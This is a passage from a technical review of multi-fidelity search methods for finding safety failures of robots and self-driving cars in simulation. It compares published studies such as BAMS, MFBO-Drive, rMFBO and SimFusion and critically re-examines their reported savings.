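Chaudhuri, Marques and Willcox (2019), in *mfEGRA*, split the decision in two. Their method first picks the scenario, without considering the price or the level. It uses the expected feasibility function, which is the average of

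max(0, 2s(x) − |margin|)

over the target margins the surrogate considers possible. This is large where the predicted margin is near zero and the uncertainty is high. With a standard deviation of 0.2 m, a scenario with a predicted margin of zero scores 0.24 m, and one with a predicted margin of 0.4 m scores 0.08 m. Halving the standard deviation at zero halves the score, so the search moves on from parts of the boundary it already knows.

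The method then picks the level. For each level, it calculates how much a run of the chosen scenario should change the predictions across all scenarios, gives more weight to scenarios near the boundary, and divides by the resources the run needs. This takes much less computation than comparing every pair of scenario and level. But unlike CLoVER, the method can't choose a scenario on the grounds that a low-fidelity run there would be especially informative.

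Whenever either method chooses the target level, it also runs the same scenario at all the lower-fidelity levels. This practice is worth copying because it takes few extra resources and gives paired results for every target run, which show the discrepancy directly.

On the function that Marques and colleagues used, mfEGRA reached the required accuracy with computation equal to 26 target runs, against 48 for the single-level version. Marques and colleagues' method and mfEGRA stop by different criteria, so 26 and 18.1 aren't comparable. On a simulated acoustic horn with three inputs, where the low-fidelity model was 40 times faster than the target, mfEGRA saved 24 per cent of the computation. Chaudhuri and colleagues attribute the smaller saving to the smaller difference in speed between the models, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the saving on the same horn rose to 45 per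 cent when they limited the search to 100,000 scenarios drawn in advance. In those tests, 30 to 38 per cent of scenarios failed, far more than a tester would expect of a finished robot. On a harder version of the horn with four inputs, where 0.7 per cent failed, the saving was 48 per cent, though this rests on only ten repeated searches.

### The failure rate

Some scenarios are much more common than others, but a boundary doesn't show this. Collisions above 1.92 m/s matter less if the robot exceeds that speed once a year than if it does so every hour. The failure rate weights each scenario by how often it occurs.

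Gong, Feng and Pan (2022), in *An adaptive multi-fidelity sampling framework for safety analysis*, estimate this rate for a self-driving car when another car pulls in front of it. They describe each scenario by the gap between the cars and the speed at which it is closing, and take the distribution of these two numbers from 414,770 recorded events. If a scenario fails with probability p, the uncertainty about whether it fails is √(p(1 − p)). They choose the run they expect to reduce the average uncertainty most per unit of computing time.

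The target level was a simple model of the car's speed control with a time step of 0.2 seconds, and the cheap levels used longer steps. The last column of the table shows the price, in target runs, at which 70 per cent of repeated searches came within 10 per cent of the true rate:

| Cheap level's time step | Price of a target run, in cheap runs | Failure rate at the cheap level | Cheap runs chosen per target run | Total price |
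|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cheap level | – | – | – | 82 |
| 0.5 s | 2.5 | 8% too low | 6.6 | 42 |
| 1 s | 5 | 19% too low | 6.2 | 38 |
| 2 s | 10 | 25% too low | 8.2 | 39 |
| 5 s | 25 | 217% too high | 4.1 | Over 60 |

Three of the four low-fidelity levels halved the resources the search needed. The crudest level produced a whole region of false alarms. The rule chose fewer runs at that level, even though each used a 25th of the resources of a target run, because the target runs had exposed the error. The search was still slow, which Gong and colleagues attribute to the 200 misleading low-fidelity runs it started with. A tester who doubts a simulator should therefore start with only a few runs in it.

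### BAMS: measuring the rate while finding new failures

Sinha and colleagues at Waymo designed Bayesian adaptive multifidelity sampling (BAMS) to estimate how often new driving software fails before its release, and to find examples of failures for developers to fix. Its scenarios are 44,911 short segments of logged driving. One neural network turns an overhead picture of each segment into 512 numbers, and a second reduces these to 12. Similar traffic situations should then have similar numbers, as a Gaussian process requires. The researchers set the threshold for a near-collision so that 1 per cent of segments, or about 449, count as failures.

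The surrogate predicts the time to collision and converts it into a probability p(x) that segment x fails. The variance of the verdict is p(x)(1 − p(x)), which is 0.25 when the surrogate has no idea and close to zero when it is nearly sure. BAMS tries to minimize the average of this variance over all segments. If J is the average the surrogate expects after the runs already chosen, the next choice is the segment x and level i with the highest value of

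(J − J after adding x at level i) / cᵢ

Minimizing the variance of the estimated failure rate would be more direct, but it would require comparing about a billion pairs of segments for each candidate run. Sinha and colleagues prove that the average variance is never smaller than the variance of the estimated rate, so reducing the average also lowers the upper limit on the rate's variance. Minimizing the average also favours runs in common kinds of traffic that nobody has tested, because each one improves the predictions for many segments, while a run in an unusual situation improves only a few.

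The low-fidelity level used five of the 32 rollouts, so it took 5/32 of the computation. BAMS divides the segments into six clusters, searches each for good candidates, and then picks the best of them, which made selection 17 times faster.

The search began with a budget of 20 full runs on random segments, followed by two batches with a budget of 15 each. Spent entirely on the cheap level, a batch would buy 96 runs. The researchers refitted the surrogate after each batch, and then used it to pick about 2,246 further segments for full runs. They measured the share of all failing segments that this final draw contained, called the recall, and the variance of the estimated failure rate divided by the square of the true rate:

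| How the search chose its runs | Recall | Relative variance of the rate |
|---|---|---|
| BAMS, two levels | 0.511 | 0.0085 |
| Same rule, full level only | 0.388 | 0.0097 |
| Random runs at two levels, with a surrogate | 0.460 | 0.0143 |
| Random runs at the full level, with a surrogate | 0.368 | 0.0570 |
| Cross-entropy method | 0.096 | 0.0443 |
| Random sampling, no surrogate | 0.048 | 0.1350 |

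BAMS found about 229 of the 449 failures, compared with 174 using one level and 22 using random sampling. These numbers depend on the final draw, which used about 45 times the budget of the search. Together, the search and the draw still used only about 5 per cent of the budget needed to run every segment in full.

Most of the improvement in recall came from using a surrogate. With random runs at the full level, the surrogate alone raised recall from 0.048 to 0.368. Adding the cheap level raised it to 0.460, and the acquisition rule added the last 0.051. The rule helped more with estimating the failure rate. With one level, it cut the relative variance to about a sixth of that from random runs.

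Adding the second level did little to make the estimated failure rate more precise. The typical error was 0.0085 with two levels and 0.0097 with one, or 9 and 10 per cent of the true rate. The difference between the two errors is about the size of the standard error of the 0.0085 figure.

The paper also reports a variance 15 times smaller than with random sampling, which seems to overstate the improvement. Its baseline gave each segment a random score and sampled by score, which adds noise, and its relative variance was 0.135. By the standard formula, drawing 2,246 segments with equal probability should give about 0.044, so the improvement over plain random sampling would be about fivefold.

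The cross-entropy method repeatedly draws samples, keeps the most dangerous ones and shifts the next draw towards them. The segments in its last batch were fairly dangerous but came from only some of the failure regions, so its recall was below 0.1.

The BAMS experiment didn't test the main difficulty in robot testing, a difference in physics between levels, because both of its levels used the same simulator. Using five rollouts adds random error that more rollouts would reduce, but more rollouts would not correct the error from a simulator that models the brakes wrongly.

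The surrogate also suits this easy case particularly well because it treats the low-fidelity result as the target result plus an independent error. That is roughly true of a result from a random subset of rollouts. In the braking example, the simulator's error is far from independent because it grows as the real margin shrinks. Sinha and colleagues also chose the number of rollouts in the subset, the number of clusters and a setting of the final draw by trying alternatives on the same data, so results might be worse on a new task.

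### Why a wrong surrogate doesn't bias the rate

The final draw uses importance sampling, which picks likely failures more often and then corrects for having done so. Let q(x) be the probability of drawing segment x, and N the number of segments. Each draw leads to a full run, which contributes 1/(N·q(x)) if the segment fails and zero if it passes. The estimated failure rate is the average contribution. Its expected value is

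Σ q(x) · fail(x) / (N·q(x)) = Σ fail(x) / N

where fail(x) is 1 for a failure and 0 for a pass. The probabilities q(x) cancel, and what remains is the true failure rate. The surrogate only determines q(x), and the full runs supply the verdicts. A bad surrogate therefore makes the estimate less precise but doesn't push it up or down on average, as long as every failing segment has some chance of selection.

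An unbiased estimate can still be too low most of the time. Suppose 10 of 1,000 segments fail, so the true rate is 1 per cent. The surrogate correctly predicts nine of the failures and gives each of those segments a 5 per cent chance of being picked per draw, but it predicts that the tenth is safe and gives it a 0.01 per cent chance. In 2,000 draws, the tenth has an 18 per cent chance of turning up. When it doesn't, the estimate is about 0.9 per cent, and the tester can't tell from the data that a failure is missing. When it turns up once, the estimate jumps to about 1.4 per cent. The estimates would average out to the true rate over many repetitions of the test, but a tester usually runs it only once.

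BAMS makes such cases more extreme because it draws each segment in proportion to p(x) raised to the power 2.5. A segment with a predicted failure probability of 0.1 per cent is more than five million times less likely to be drawn than one at 50 per cent. If the surrogate badly underestimates the failure probability of a whole group of segments, the final draw will almost certainly miss them all. A simple protection is to make a tenth of the draws uniformly at random from all segments and include them in q(x). No failure can then contribute more than 10 to the sum, and the estimate remains unbiased.

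Testers don't have to use the same draw to find failures and to estimate the failure rate. When Sinha and colleagues ranked the segments by predicted failure probability, the top 2,246 contained about 80 per cent of the failures, compared with 51 per cent in the random draw. A tester who only wants failures to fix is better off running the top of the list. But those runs alone can't give an unbiased failure rate, because segments further down the list can't be selected.

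## What joint-model searches have saved in published tests

The low-fidelity level in the BAMS experiment by Sinha and colleagues was only a smaller sample of the same simulation. Three other studies searched for failures with joint models whose low-fidelity levels simulate the system differently. They report savings of about 3 to 70 per cent, by different measures. The target level in all three was a simulator, so they don't show how many physical robot trials a joint model would save.

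### Three tasks with an assumed price

In 2022, Shahrooei and colleagues tested learned controllers on three simulated tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, driving an underpowered car up a hill by building momentum, and landing a spacecraft. For the low-fidelity level, they added noise to the target simulator's state or rounded it, and assumed that each run took a fifth as much computation as a run at the target level. They compared the joint search with random search and with Bayesian optimization at the target level alone. Each method had the same number of runs on a given task, between 25 and 35, and the researchers repeated each search 15 times.

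| Task | Fewer target runs (noise / rounding) | Lowest margin, joint search (noise / rounding) | Lowest margin, target only | Lowest margin, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart and pole | 20% / 10% | −0.102 / −0.102 | −0.099 | −0.098 |
| Mountain car | 24% / 12% | −0.054 / −0.054 | −0.051 | −0.042 |
| Lunar lander | 23% / 20% | −0.362 / −0.492 | −0.551 | −0.291 |

The saving in resources is smaller than the reduction in target runs, because the lower-fidelity runs that replaced them also use resources. If 6 of 30 runs move to the lower-fidelity level, resource use falls from 30 units to 25.2, or 16 per cent. Across the three tasks, the saving ranges from 8 to 19 per cent.

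On the lunar lander, the search that used only the target level found a more severe failure on average than the joint search did, so the joint search offered no benefit to a tester looking for the worst case. On the other two tasks, the joint search reached slightly lower margins. However, Shahrooei and colleagues don't mention rerunning the cheap level's failures at the target level, so some of those margins may occur only in the cheap simulator.

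Failures also seem to have been very easy to find. The scenarios shift the cart by up to 2 units in either direction, but the requirement allows only 1. If the shift applies at the start of the run, half of all scenarios fail before the controller acts. For the lander, which must stay within 0.1 of the centre but can start up to 0.5 away, the figure would be 80 per cent. Such tests are weak evidence of how the method would perform on a robot that rarely fails.

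### Five tasks with measured prices

The 2024 study by Shahrooei and colleagues is stronger evidence, because they measured how long runs took in each simulator and reran failures from the faster simulators in the target one. They kept the cart and pole and the lunar lander, and added highway driving, merging and roundabouts. Each search made 200 runs, and they repeated each one 750 times with two simulators and again with a third in between. Their formula counts a run in a faster simulator as more than the time it takes, so the savings in hours may be larger than reported.

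In the reruns, joint searches gave fewer false alarms than searches in a cheaper simulator alone. The share of reported failures that were real was about 26 per cent higher on the cart and pole, 30 per cent on the lander and 12 per cent on the highway, with larger gains on the other two tasks.

The main result is how much less the joint search used per real failure than Bayesian optimization at the target level alone. In the table, the average resource use per run is calculated from the published figure for each level and the share of runs at that level, with a target run counted as 1. The last column shows how many times more real failures per run the two-level search would need than the target-only search to produce the reported saving.

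| Task | Target runs, two levels | Average price of a run, two levels | Saving per real failure, two levels | Saving per real failure, three levels | Real failures per run, two levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart and pole | 23% | 0.27 | 32% | 50% | 0.40 |
| Lunar lander | 27% | 0.43 | 65% | 69% | 1.24 |
| Highway | 11% | 0.17 | 26% | 18% | 0.23 |
| Merging | 8% | 0.44 | 58% (printed as 2.7%) | 2.7% (printed as 58%) | 1.04 |
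| Roundabout | 13% | 0.16 | 70% | 61% | 0.53 |

The paper lists savings on the merging task of 2.7 per cent for two levels and 58 per cent for three, but these figures are almost certainly swapped. The three-level search made half its runs at the target level and 31 per cent in a middle simulator that took nearly as much effort, so its average run took 0.83 times the effort of a target-level run. To save 58 per cent per failure, it would have needed to find twice as many real failures per run as the target-only search. But Shahrooei and colleagues report that the target-only search found more failures on this task than either joint search. They also write that adding the middle level brought the effort per failure close to that of the target-only search, which fits a saving of 2.7 per cent. Even with the figures swapped, a 58 per cent saving for two levels implies slightly more failures per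 run than the target-only search found, perhaps because of rounding or averaging.

The cart-and-pole figures may also be in the wrong order. The text reports a larger saving with three levels than with two, but later cites this task as one where the third level reduced the saving, so it's unclear whether the third level helped. It made little difference on the lander, where the middle and low-fidelity simulators were similar, and it reduced the saving on the three driving tasks. A tester should probably start with two levels and add a third only if it corrects the low-fidelity simulator's errors.

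The joint search saved resources mainly because its runs used fewer of them on average. On the highway task, it found fewer than a quarter as many real failures per run as the target-only search, but its average run used only a sixth of the resources. The target-only search found more failures in 200 runs on every task except the lander.

Shahrooei and colleagues also tested two improved searches that use only the target level. TuRBO-1 searches a box around the worst scenario found so far, enlarging the box after a series of successes and shrinking it after a series of failures. πBO gives more weight to scenarios that an expert expects to fail, in this case those near the ends of each range. TuRBO-1 found the most real failures in the cart-and-pole, highway and merging tests, and πBO found the most in the lander test. The joint searches still needed less testing effort per failure, except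 in the highway test, where TuRBO-1 needed less than the three-level version. A better search at one level can therefore provide part of the joint search's advantage over ordinary Bayesian optimization.

### Self-driving tests at four update rates

Osikowicz and colleagues tried a joint search, MFBO-Drive, on a much larger problem. Each scenario is a list of 461 numbers that describes the roads and up to 40 other vehicles. The simulator runs at four levels of fidelity, from 10 to 60 updates per second, which count as 1, 2, 3 and 6 units of computation. The search looks for the lowest driving score, which is the share of the route completed times the share of time in the correct lane, multiplied by 0.60 for each collision with a vehicle and 0.65 for each with a sidewalk. A car that completes its route in the correct lane but hits two vehicles scores 0.36.

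A Gaussian process predicted these scores worse than a constant guess. The researchers replaced it with a random forest, which averages the predictions of 100 decision trees and uses the spread between them as the uncertainty. It explained 83 per cent of the variation in a test on 1,000 scenarios, each run at all four rates. That figure may overstate its accuracy during a search. If the test split individual runs at random instead of whole scenarios, the forest could often use a scenario's score at one rate to predict its score at another. It can't do this during a search, because MFBO-Drive never runs a scenario twice.

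The rule picks the scenario that looks worst at the target level, allowing for uncertainty. It then chooses the lowest update rate whose predicted score is close enough to the one predicted at the target level. In early trials, the standard method relied too much on runs at low update rates and settled on misleading scenarios. Osikowicz and colleagues therefore add a 10 per cent chance at each step of forcing a run at the target level.

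The researchers ran 100,000 scenarios at the target level to find the lowest score. They gave each search a budget of 600 units, enough for 100 target runs, and repeated it 50 times. Throughout each search, they measured the gap between the score of the worst scenario found so far and the lowest score. MFBO-Drive's average gap over the whole search was 16.8 per cent smaller than that of Bayesian optimization at the target level, and 36.7 per cent smaller than that of random search.

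The 16.8 per cent is not a saving in time, and the study doesn't count failures. The lead over the single-level search also disappeared as the budget grew:

| Budget used (units) | Chance that MFBO-Drive is ahead of the single-level search | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 68% | 0.002 |
| 200 | 60% | 0.09 |
| 300 | 53% | 0.57 |
| 600 | 48% | 0.67 |

Some of the early lead probably comes from the random runs at the start. Both methods used 60 units on these, enough for 10 runs of the single-level search and about 20 of MFBO-Drive, which drew its levels at random. The study shows a benefit for testers who have to stop early, but none for those who can do 50 or more target runs.

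Forcing half the runs to the target level made the average gap 22 per cent worse, while forcing none made it 8 per cent better but left some searches unstable. In most of these scenarios the update rate hardly affected the score, so runs at low rates were unusually reliable. The result therefore isn't a good reason to drop the forced runs on a real robot. A search run entirely at 10 updates per second might have done well for the same reason, but Osikowicz and colleagues didn't include one.

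### When a cheap level is worth using

A joint model has an advantage only if the discrepancy is simpler to model than the target margin. *Uncertainty-aware multi-fidelity surrogate modeling with noisy data* (2024) states this assumption explicitly. The braking robot meets this condition because its margin is a curve and its discrepancy is a straight line. If the discrepancy is as complicated as the margin, the tester still needs as many target runs as before, in addition to the simulator runs.

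In *Best Practices for Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Optimization in Materials and Molecular Research*, Sabanza-Gil, Barbano and colleagues (2024) looked for numerical limits by varying how much budget each cheap run used and how well it predicted the target. They measured predictive quality by R², the share of the variation in target results that a straight-line fit to the cheap results explains. They reported savings as a discount, the fraction of the single-level search's budget that the joint search saved in achieving 90 per cent of the same improvement. A negative discount means the joint search used more budget than the single-level search.

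| Problem | Price of a cheap run, in target runs | R² | Best discount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two artificial functions | 0.1 | above 0.9 | 53% and 33% |
| Same functions | 0.5 | below 0.75 | −7% and −11% |
| Porous materials for separating gases | 0.065 | 0.98 | 68% |
| How readily molecules dissolve | 0.1 | 0.88 | 59% |
| Polarizability of molecules | 0.167 | 0.99 | 56% |
| Same, with a worse cheap level | 0.5 | 0.49 | 7% |

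A second acquisition rule never reached the required result when it used the worse low-fidelity level in the last row. Sabanza-Gil and colleagues suggest using a joint search when a low-fidelity run takes less than about a tenth of the resources of a high-fidelity run and R² is above about 0.8. They present these limits as a guide and do not guarantee them.

In robot testing, the limit on the low-fidelity simulator's relative compute doesn't separate large savings from small ones. The lander's low-fidelity simulator used 0.22 times as much compute as the high-fidelity one, well over the limit, yet the joint search saved 65 per cent per failure. For the highway, the ratio was only 0.07 and the saving was 26 per cent. The quality of the low-fidelity simulator and the difficulty of the search evidently matter as much as the compute ratio.

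R² is hard to estimate from a few real trials. Sabanza-Gil and colleagues calculated it from 100 pairs of results, although their searches had budgets of 30 to 50 target runs. They could do this because they used known functions and existing data. A robot tester might have ten pairs. If those ten give an R² of 0.81, a 95 per cent interval for the true value runs from about 0.4 to 0.95, which is too wide to show whether the simulator is good enough.

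R² can also be high when a simulator misses the failures that matter. It is 0.997 for the braking robot's five speeds on a dry floor, although the simulator shows no collisions. The joint model can correct that error. But suppose one scenario in 20 has a wet floor, which the simulator doesn't model. R² over all scenarios is still 0.94, well above the limit, because the wet ones are too rare to lower it much. A tester should therefore calculate R² separately for conditions the simulator omits, even if that takes a few extra target runs.

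The discount also depends on how good a result the tester wants. When Sabanza-Gil and colleagues required the joint search to match the single-level search's final result, instead of achieving 90 per cent of the improvement, it needed more resources on both artificial functions. MFBO-Drive's lead faded in a similar way. Low-fidelity runs help rule out large parts of the search space early on, but they help less near the end, when small errors in the simulator matter more.

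### When a cheap level makes the search worse

A joint model can fail to ignore a useless simulator, as Mikkola, Martinelli and colleagues (2022) show in *Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Optimization with Unreliable Information Sources*. Their target was an artificial function with six inputs, and each low-fidelity run used 0.2 units of the budget. The joint search beat the single-level search when the low-fidelity level was a biased version of the target. When they replaced that level with an unrelated function, the joint search never caught up with the single-level search, on average over 100 repeats. They suggest that it used too much of its budget learning that the levels were unrelated. Even when each low-fidelity run used 0.8 units, one acquisition rule still used 82 per cent of its budget on the unrelated function.

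Their safeguard, rMFBO, runs a second, more cautious search alongside the joint one. The cautious search has its own Gaussian process and considers only target runs. At each step both searches propose a run, and the method follows the cautious proposal unless two conditions hold:

1. The joint model is already fairly certain of the target result for the cautious proposal, with a standard deviation of at most c₁.
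2. The joint search's own proposal should provide at least c₂ of information about the best target result per unit of price.

If both conditions hold, the method performs the run the joint search proposed. It then gives the cautious search the joint model's prediction for its own proposed run, as if that run had been performed, so the cautious search can continue much as it would have alone. If c₁ is zero, the method becomes an ordinary single-level search.

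In tests with one useful low-fidelity level and two poor ones, the standard methods made around 40 per cent of their runs at the poor levels on one of the two problems, while rMFBO mostly avoided those levels. In tests with one very good low-fidelity level, rMFBO kept most of the benefit under one acquisition rule but fell behind the standard method under another.

Mikkola and colleagues also prove that, if c₁ is small enough, rMFBO will with high probability do at most slightly worse than the single-level search. The bound on this shortfall grows exponentially with the number of target runs, so the guarantee is of little use beyond the first few. For two inputs and ten target runs, the bound is at least 20,480 times the tolerance that sets c₁.

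A more serious limitation for safety testing is that the proof assumes the joint model is correct. The first condition relies on the model's estimate of its uncertainty. Suppose the model predicts a margin of 0.5 m with a standard deviation of 0.02 m for a scenario in which the robot actually collides. The scenario meets the first condition, and if it also meets the second, the method skips the target run and gives the cautious search the false margin of 0.5 m. The safeguard therefore protects against an uninformative simulator only when the joint model's estimated uncertainty is high enough to reflect the simulator's poor predictions.

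*Robust Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Optimization with Deep Kernel and Partition* (Zhang, 2025) proposes a different safeguard, which divides up the search space and samples at random to depend less on assumptions about how the levels relate. MFBO-Drive's forced target runs are cruder, but they are a sensible minimum for any joint search because they don't depend on the model's estimate of its own accuracy.

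### How to judge a claimed saving

A fair comparison gives each method the same total resources. In the highway tests by Shahrooei and colleagues, the joint search found 77 per cent fewer real failures than the target-only search with the same number of runs, but it would have found about 35 per cent more with the same resources. Only the second figure is relevant to a tester limited by computing time.

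The total should include the reruns that confirm failures at the target level. On the highway, the two-level search made about 21 target runs and 179 cheap ones, together equivalent to 33.5 target runs. Shahrooei and colleagues don't say whether their figures include the reruns. If they don't, 12 reruns would cancel the 26 per cent saving, and a search with 179 cheap runs could easily report more than 12 failures. Leaving out the reruns would be even more misleading on a physical robot, where each one takes someone's time.

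The total should also include runs made before the search. The almost 18-fold speed-up that Schlichting and colleagues report for SAVME applies after its learning phase. Sorokin and colleagues gave all methods equal time and confirmed the failures at the target level, but their method also needs a set of paired runs beforehand. Such preparation can save runs overall if the tester reuses it. If it takes the equivalent of 50 target runs, and each later search saves 26 of 100, two searches save 52 runs, slightly more than the preparation took. This assumes the preparation is still valid after the robot's software has changed.

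The comparison also needs strong alternatives. Random search is too weak, since a single-level model already did much better on MFBO-Drive's problem. Running the same method only at the target level shows what the extra level adds, and running a specialized method such as TuRBO-1 shows whether a better single-level search would do as well. The third alternative is to search only in the lower-fidelity simulator and rerun its failures at the target level. Shahrooei and colleagues ran searches in the lower-fidelity simulators, but they compared the resources used per failure only for joint and target-only searches, so a tester can't tell whether the lower-fidelity simulator would have provided the saving without the joint model.

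Finally, a search can need little testing per failure and still be narrow. If the braking robot hits the person at 2.30, 2.31 and 2.32 m/s, that counts as three failures but reveals only one fault. A search that also finds the wet-floor collision has achieved more, even if it finds fewer failures and needs more testing for each one.

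## Passing scenarios between simulators without a joint model

Two other ways of combining simulators don't need a joint model, because they don't predict the target margin. One finds a scenario in which the system fails in a cheap simulator, then adapts the scenario until the system also fails in the target simulator. The other learns in which scenarios the two simulators give the same pass-or-fail result, and uses the cheap one only for those scenarios.

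### Adapting a cheap failure to the target simulator

*Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing and the Backward Algorithm* (Koren, Nassar and Kochenderfer, 2021) tests a simulated car that approaches a crosswalk at 11.2 m/s while a pedestrian crosses. A scenario here is a sequence of choices made by a neural network, which sets the pedestrian's acceleration and the noise added to the car's measurements at each time step. The network learns by trial and error which choices cause a collision. Likely choices earn more reward than unlikely ones, and a run without a collision earns a heavy penalty, so training pushes the network toward the most probable collision.

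This learning is slow because a collision may need many right choices in a row. *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration* (Salimans and Chen, 2018) solves the same problem in a video game with the backward algorithm, which starts training near the end of a recorded success. Suppose success takes 20 correct choices in a row, each between two options. A network that starts from the beginning needs on the order of 2²⁰, or a million, random steps to succeed once. If it starts one choice from the end, and the starting point moves back one choice each time it learns, it needs on the order of 20², or 400, steps in total.

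In a failure search, the recorded success is a collision from the cheap simulator. Koren and colleagues' version works as follows:

1. Search in the cheap simulator until a collision occurs.
2. Replay the same decisions in the target simulator and record the states they lead to. If the cheap simulator has longer time steps, repeat each decision to fill the gap.
3. Put the target simulator in the state ten steps before the end of the recording, and train the network from there. The network may depart from the recording, so it can find a collision that the original decisions narrowly miss.
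4. After a batch of runs that includes a collision, move the starting point back four steps. After a set number of batches without one, move it back anyway.
5. Continue to the beginning of the recording, but reject the cheap failure as a false alarm if the starting point moves back five times in a row without a collision.

A false alarm should take little computation to reject, because the first training runs last only a few steps. The network trained in the target simulator can be new or carried over from the low-fidelity search. The table shows how many simulation steps the search needed in four tests, each with a different simplification in the low-fidelity simulator.

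| Simplification at the cheap level | Steps in the cheap simulator | Target steps, direct search | Target steps, new network | Target steps, network from the cheap search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time step of 0.5 s instead of 0.1 s | 25,600 | 44,800 | 19,760 | 15,230 |
| State rounded to one decimal | 57,200 | 46,800 | 13,320 | 2,840 |
| No filter on noisy measurements | 112,000 | 44,800 | 18,600 | 2,750 |
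| No simulated lidar | 100,000 | 135,000 | 6,330 | – |

The number of target steps fell by 56 to 95 per cent, but the low-fidelity steps also take time. In the third test, 112,000 low-fidelity steps replaced about 42,000 target steps, so the method saves computation only if a target step takes at least 2.7 times as long as a low-fidelity one. Rounding the state doesn't make a simulator faster, so the second test would have used more computation than a direct search. Koren and colleagues report a single result for each search, so chance may explain part of the differences.

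Their fifth test used DriveSim, a detailed commercial simulator from NVIDIA. After 265,450 steps in the simple simulator, the backward algorithm found a collision in 4,060 DriveSim steps, and those DriveSim steps took ten hours. The researchers didn't run a direct search in DriveSim, but at that speed one of 45,000 steps, about the number in the first three tests, would take more than four and a half days.

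Reusing the network from the cheap search was faster wherever the table allows a comparison. In several other cases the reused network found no failure, while a new network did. Koren and colleagues suspect that the reused network had already settled on a narrow range of choices and no longer explored enough. They recommend trying the reused network first and starting again with a new one if it finds no failure.

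The method can't be expected to find a failure that has no close counterpart in the cheap simulator, as Koren and colleagues acknowledge. The braking robot is an extreme case because its kinematic simulator never shows a collision, so the search would never get past the first step. A tester could instead pass the closest call, the run at 2.5 m/s, to the target level, which would immediately show a collision. But this wouldn't reveal the wet-floor collision at 1.5 m/s, because the kinematic simulator gives the same margin on wet and dry floors.

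The rule for rejecting false alarms could also discard real failures. All five tests ended in a collision at the target level, so they don't show how often the rule discards a real failure. Relying on a single recording adds to the risk. *First return, then explore* (2020) describes a version of the backward algorithm that picks one of several recordings at random for each training run. The same change would suit failure search, since a low-fidelity simulator can supply many collisions with little compute.

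Finally, the target level has to be a simulator that can start from a saved state, because it is hard to put a physical robot into the middle of an emergency stop, at the right speed and distance, thousands of times.

### Moving up and down between levels

The reinforcement learning method in *Black-Box Safety Validation of Autonomous Systems* (Beard and Baheri, 2022) uses target results to correct the cheap simulator, which the backward algorithm doesn't do. For each level, the method keeps a table of what happened after each action in each state. A state-action pair counts as known once the method has tried it often enough. The search starts at the cheap level and moves up after ten known steps in a row. It moves back down after five unknown steps in a row, provided the current step is also unknown at the cheap level. Most of the exploration therefore happens where it takes the least computation.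 When the method plans at the cheap level, it uses target results wherever it has them.

A learner that has found one failure tends to repeat it. To prevent this, Beard and Baheri wait until every step on the path to a failure is known, then reduce the reward at the step where the best action has the largest lead over the second best. After enough reductions, the learner tries another path.

They tested the method on a four-by-four grid. One agent walks towards a goal, and the learner controls a second agent that tries to intercept the first. In the target version, an agent in a puddle moves as intended only 20 per cent of the time. The low-fidelity version ignores this effect. Over 25 trials, the two-level search found up to six times as many failures per sample as the target-only search early on, but the two were about equally efficient once they had learned the grid. The largest reward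 reduction raised the number of failures by up to 15 per cent.

The two agents can occupy only 256 combinations of cells, so a table is practical. The cart and pole problem has seven uncertain quantities, and even ten values of each would give ten million combinations. Beard and Baheri list the restriction to discrete problems as a main limitation.

Each search also begins from one starting position, so it can't find failures that are unreachable from there. If the two levels' estimates differ by less than a limit the tester sets, the target level uses the cheap level's estimate instead of its own. The search may then never try an action in the target simulator if it looks harmless in the cheap one. The tester has to set the limit without knowing how much the two levels really differ.

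### Learning where two simulators agree

SimFusion, the method Sorokin and colleagues developed for self-driving software, predicts whether the cheap and target simulators will give the same verdict. They argue that this yes-or-no question is much easier to learn than the behaviour of the whole driving system. The method has five steps:

1. Run a set of scenarios in both simulators. Sorokin and colleagues used 592, some drawn at random and some from a search for failures.
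2. Label each pair as agreeing or disagreeing, and train a classifier to predict the probability of agreement from the scenario's numbers.
3. Start an evolutionary search, which keeps a population of 10 to 20 scenarios, favours those closest to failure, and combines and alters their numbers to produce new ones.
4. Run each new scenario in the cheap simulator if the predicted probability of agreement is above 0.8, and in the target simulator otherwise.
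5. Use the results from both simulators to decide which scenarios survive, and repeat until the time runs out. Then rerun the cheap simulator's failures in the target simulator.

This can work even if the cheap simulator never shows a failure. For the braking robot in the earlier table, paired runs would agree at 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5 m/s and disagree at 2.0 and 2.5 m/s. The classifier would learn to send fast runs to the target level, where they end in collisions.

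A weakness of the fifth step is that it compares margins from different simulators directly. At 1.8 m/s the kinematic simulator gives a margin of 0.96 m, but the real margin is 0.15 m. If the search ran 1.8 m/s in the kinematic simulator and 1.0 m/s at the target level, where the margin is 0.95 m, it would rank the slower run as slightly more dangerous. Sorokin and colleagues acknowledge that differences between the simulators can affect the ranking.

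### What SimFusion found

Sorokin and colleagues tested two driving systems in four simulators. Autoware Mini had to brake for a crossing pedestrian and respond to a car cutting in. Its target simulator was CARLA, and its cheap one was a simple kinematic simulator. FrenetiX had to change lanes on a highway, with BeamNG.tech as the target and the 2D simulator CommonRoad as the cheap level. The researchers compared SimFusion with searches in one simulator and with a surrogate-assisted search, which skips a target run if a model confidently predicts its verdict. All methods had the same time, between 2.5 and 6 hours depending on the task, and the researchers repeated each search six times. The table gives the average number of failures confirmed at the target level, out of the scenarios each search tried:

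| Task | Cheap simulator only | Target only | Surrogate-assisted | SimFusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 17 of 663 | 76 of 360 | 164 of 310 | 247 of 410 |
| Cut-in | 0 of 613 | 129 of 320 | 88 of 825 | 177 of 305 |
| Highway lane change | 6 of 273 | 16 of 70 | 37 of 267 | 44 of 118 |

SimFusion found, on average over the three tasks, 2.1 times as many failures as the target-only search and 1.6 times as many as the surrogate-assisted search. Compared with the target-only search, it found from 1.4 times as many on the cut-in task to 3.2 times as many on the pedestrian task.

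Faster runs explain only part of this. In the pedestrian task, SimFusion tried 14 per cent more scenarios than the target-only search, but 60 per cent of its scenarios failed, compared with 21 per cent for the target-only search. In the cut-in task, it tried fewer scenarios but found more failures.

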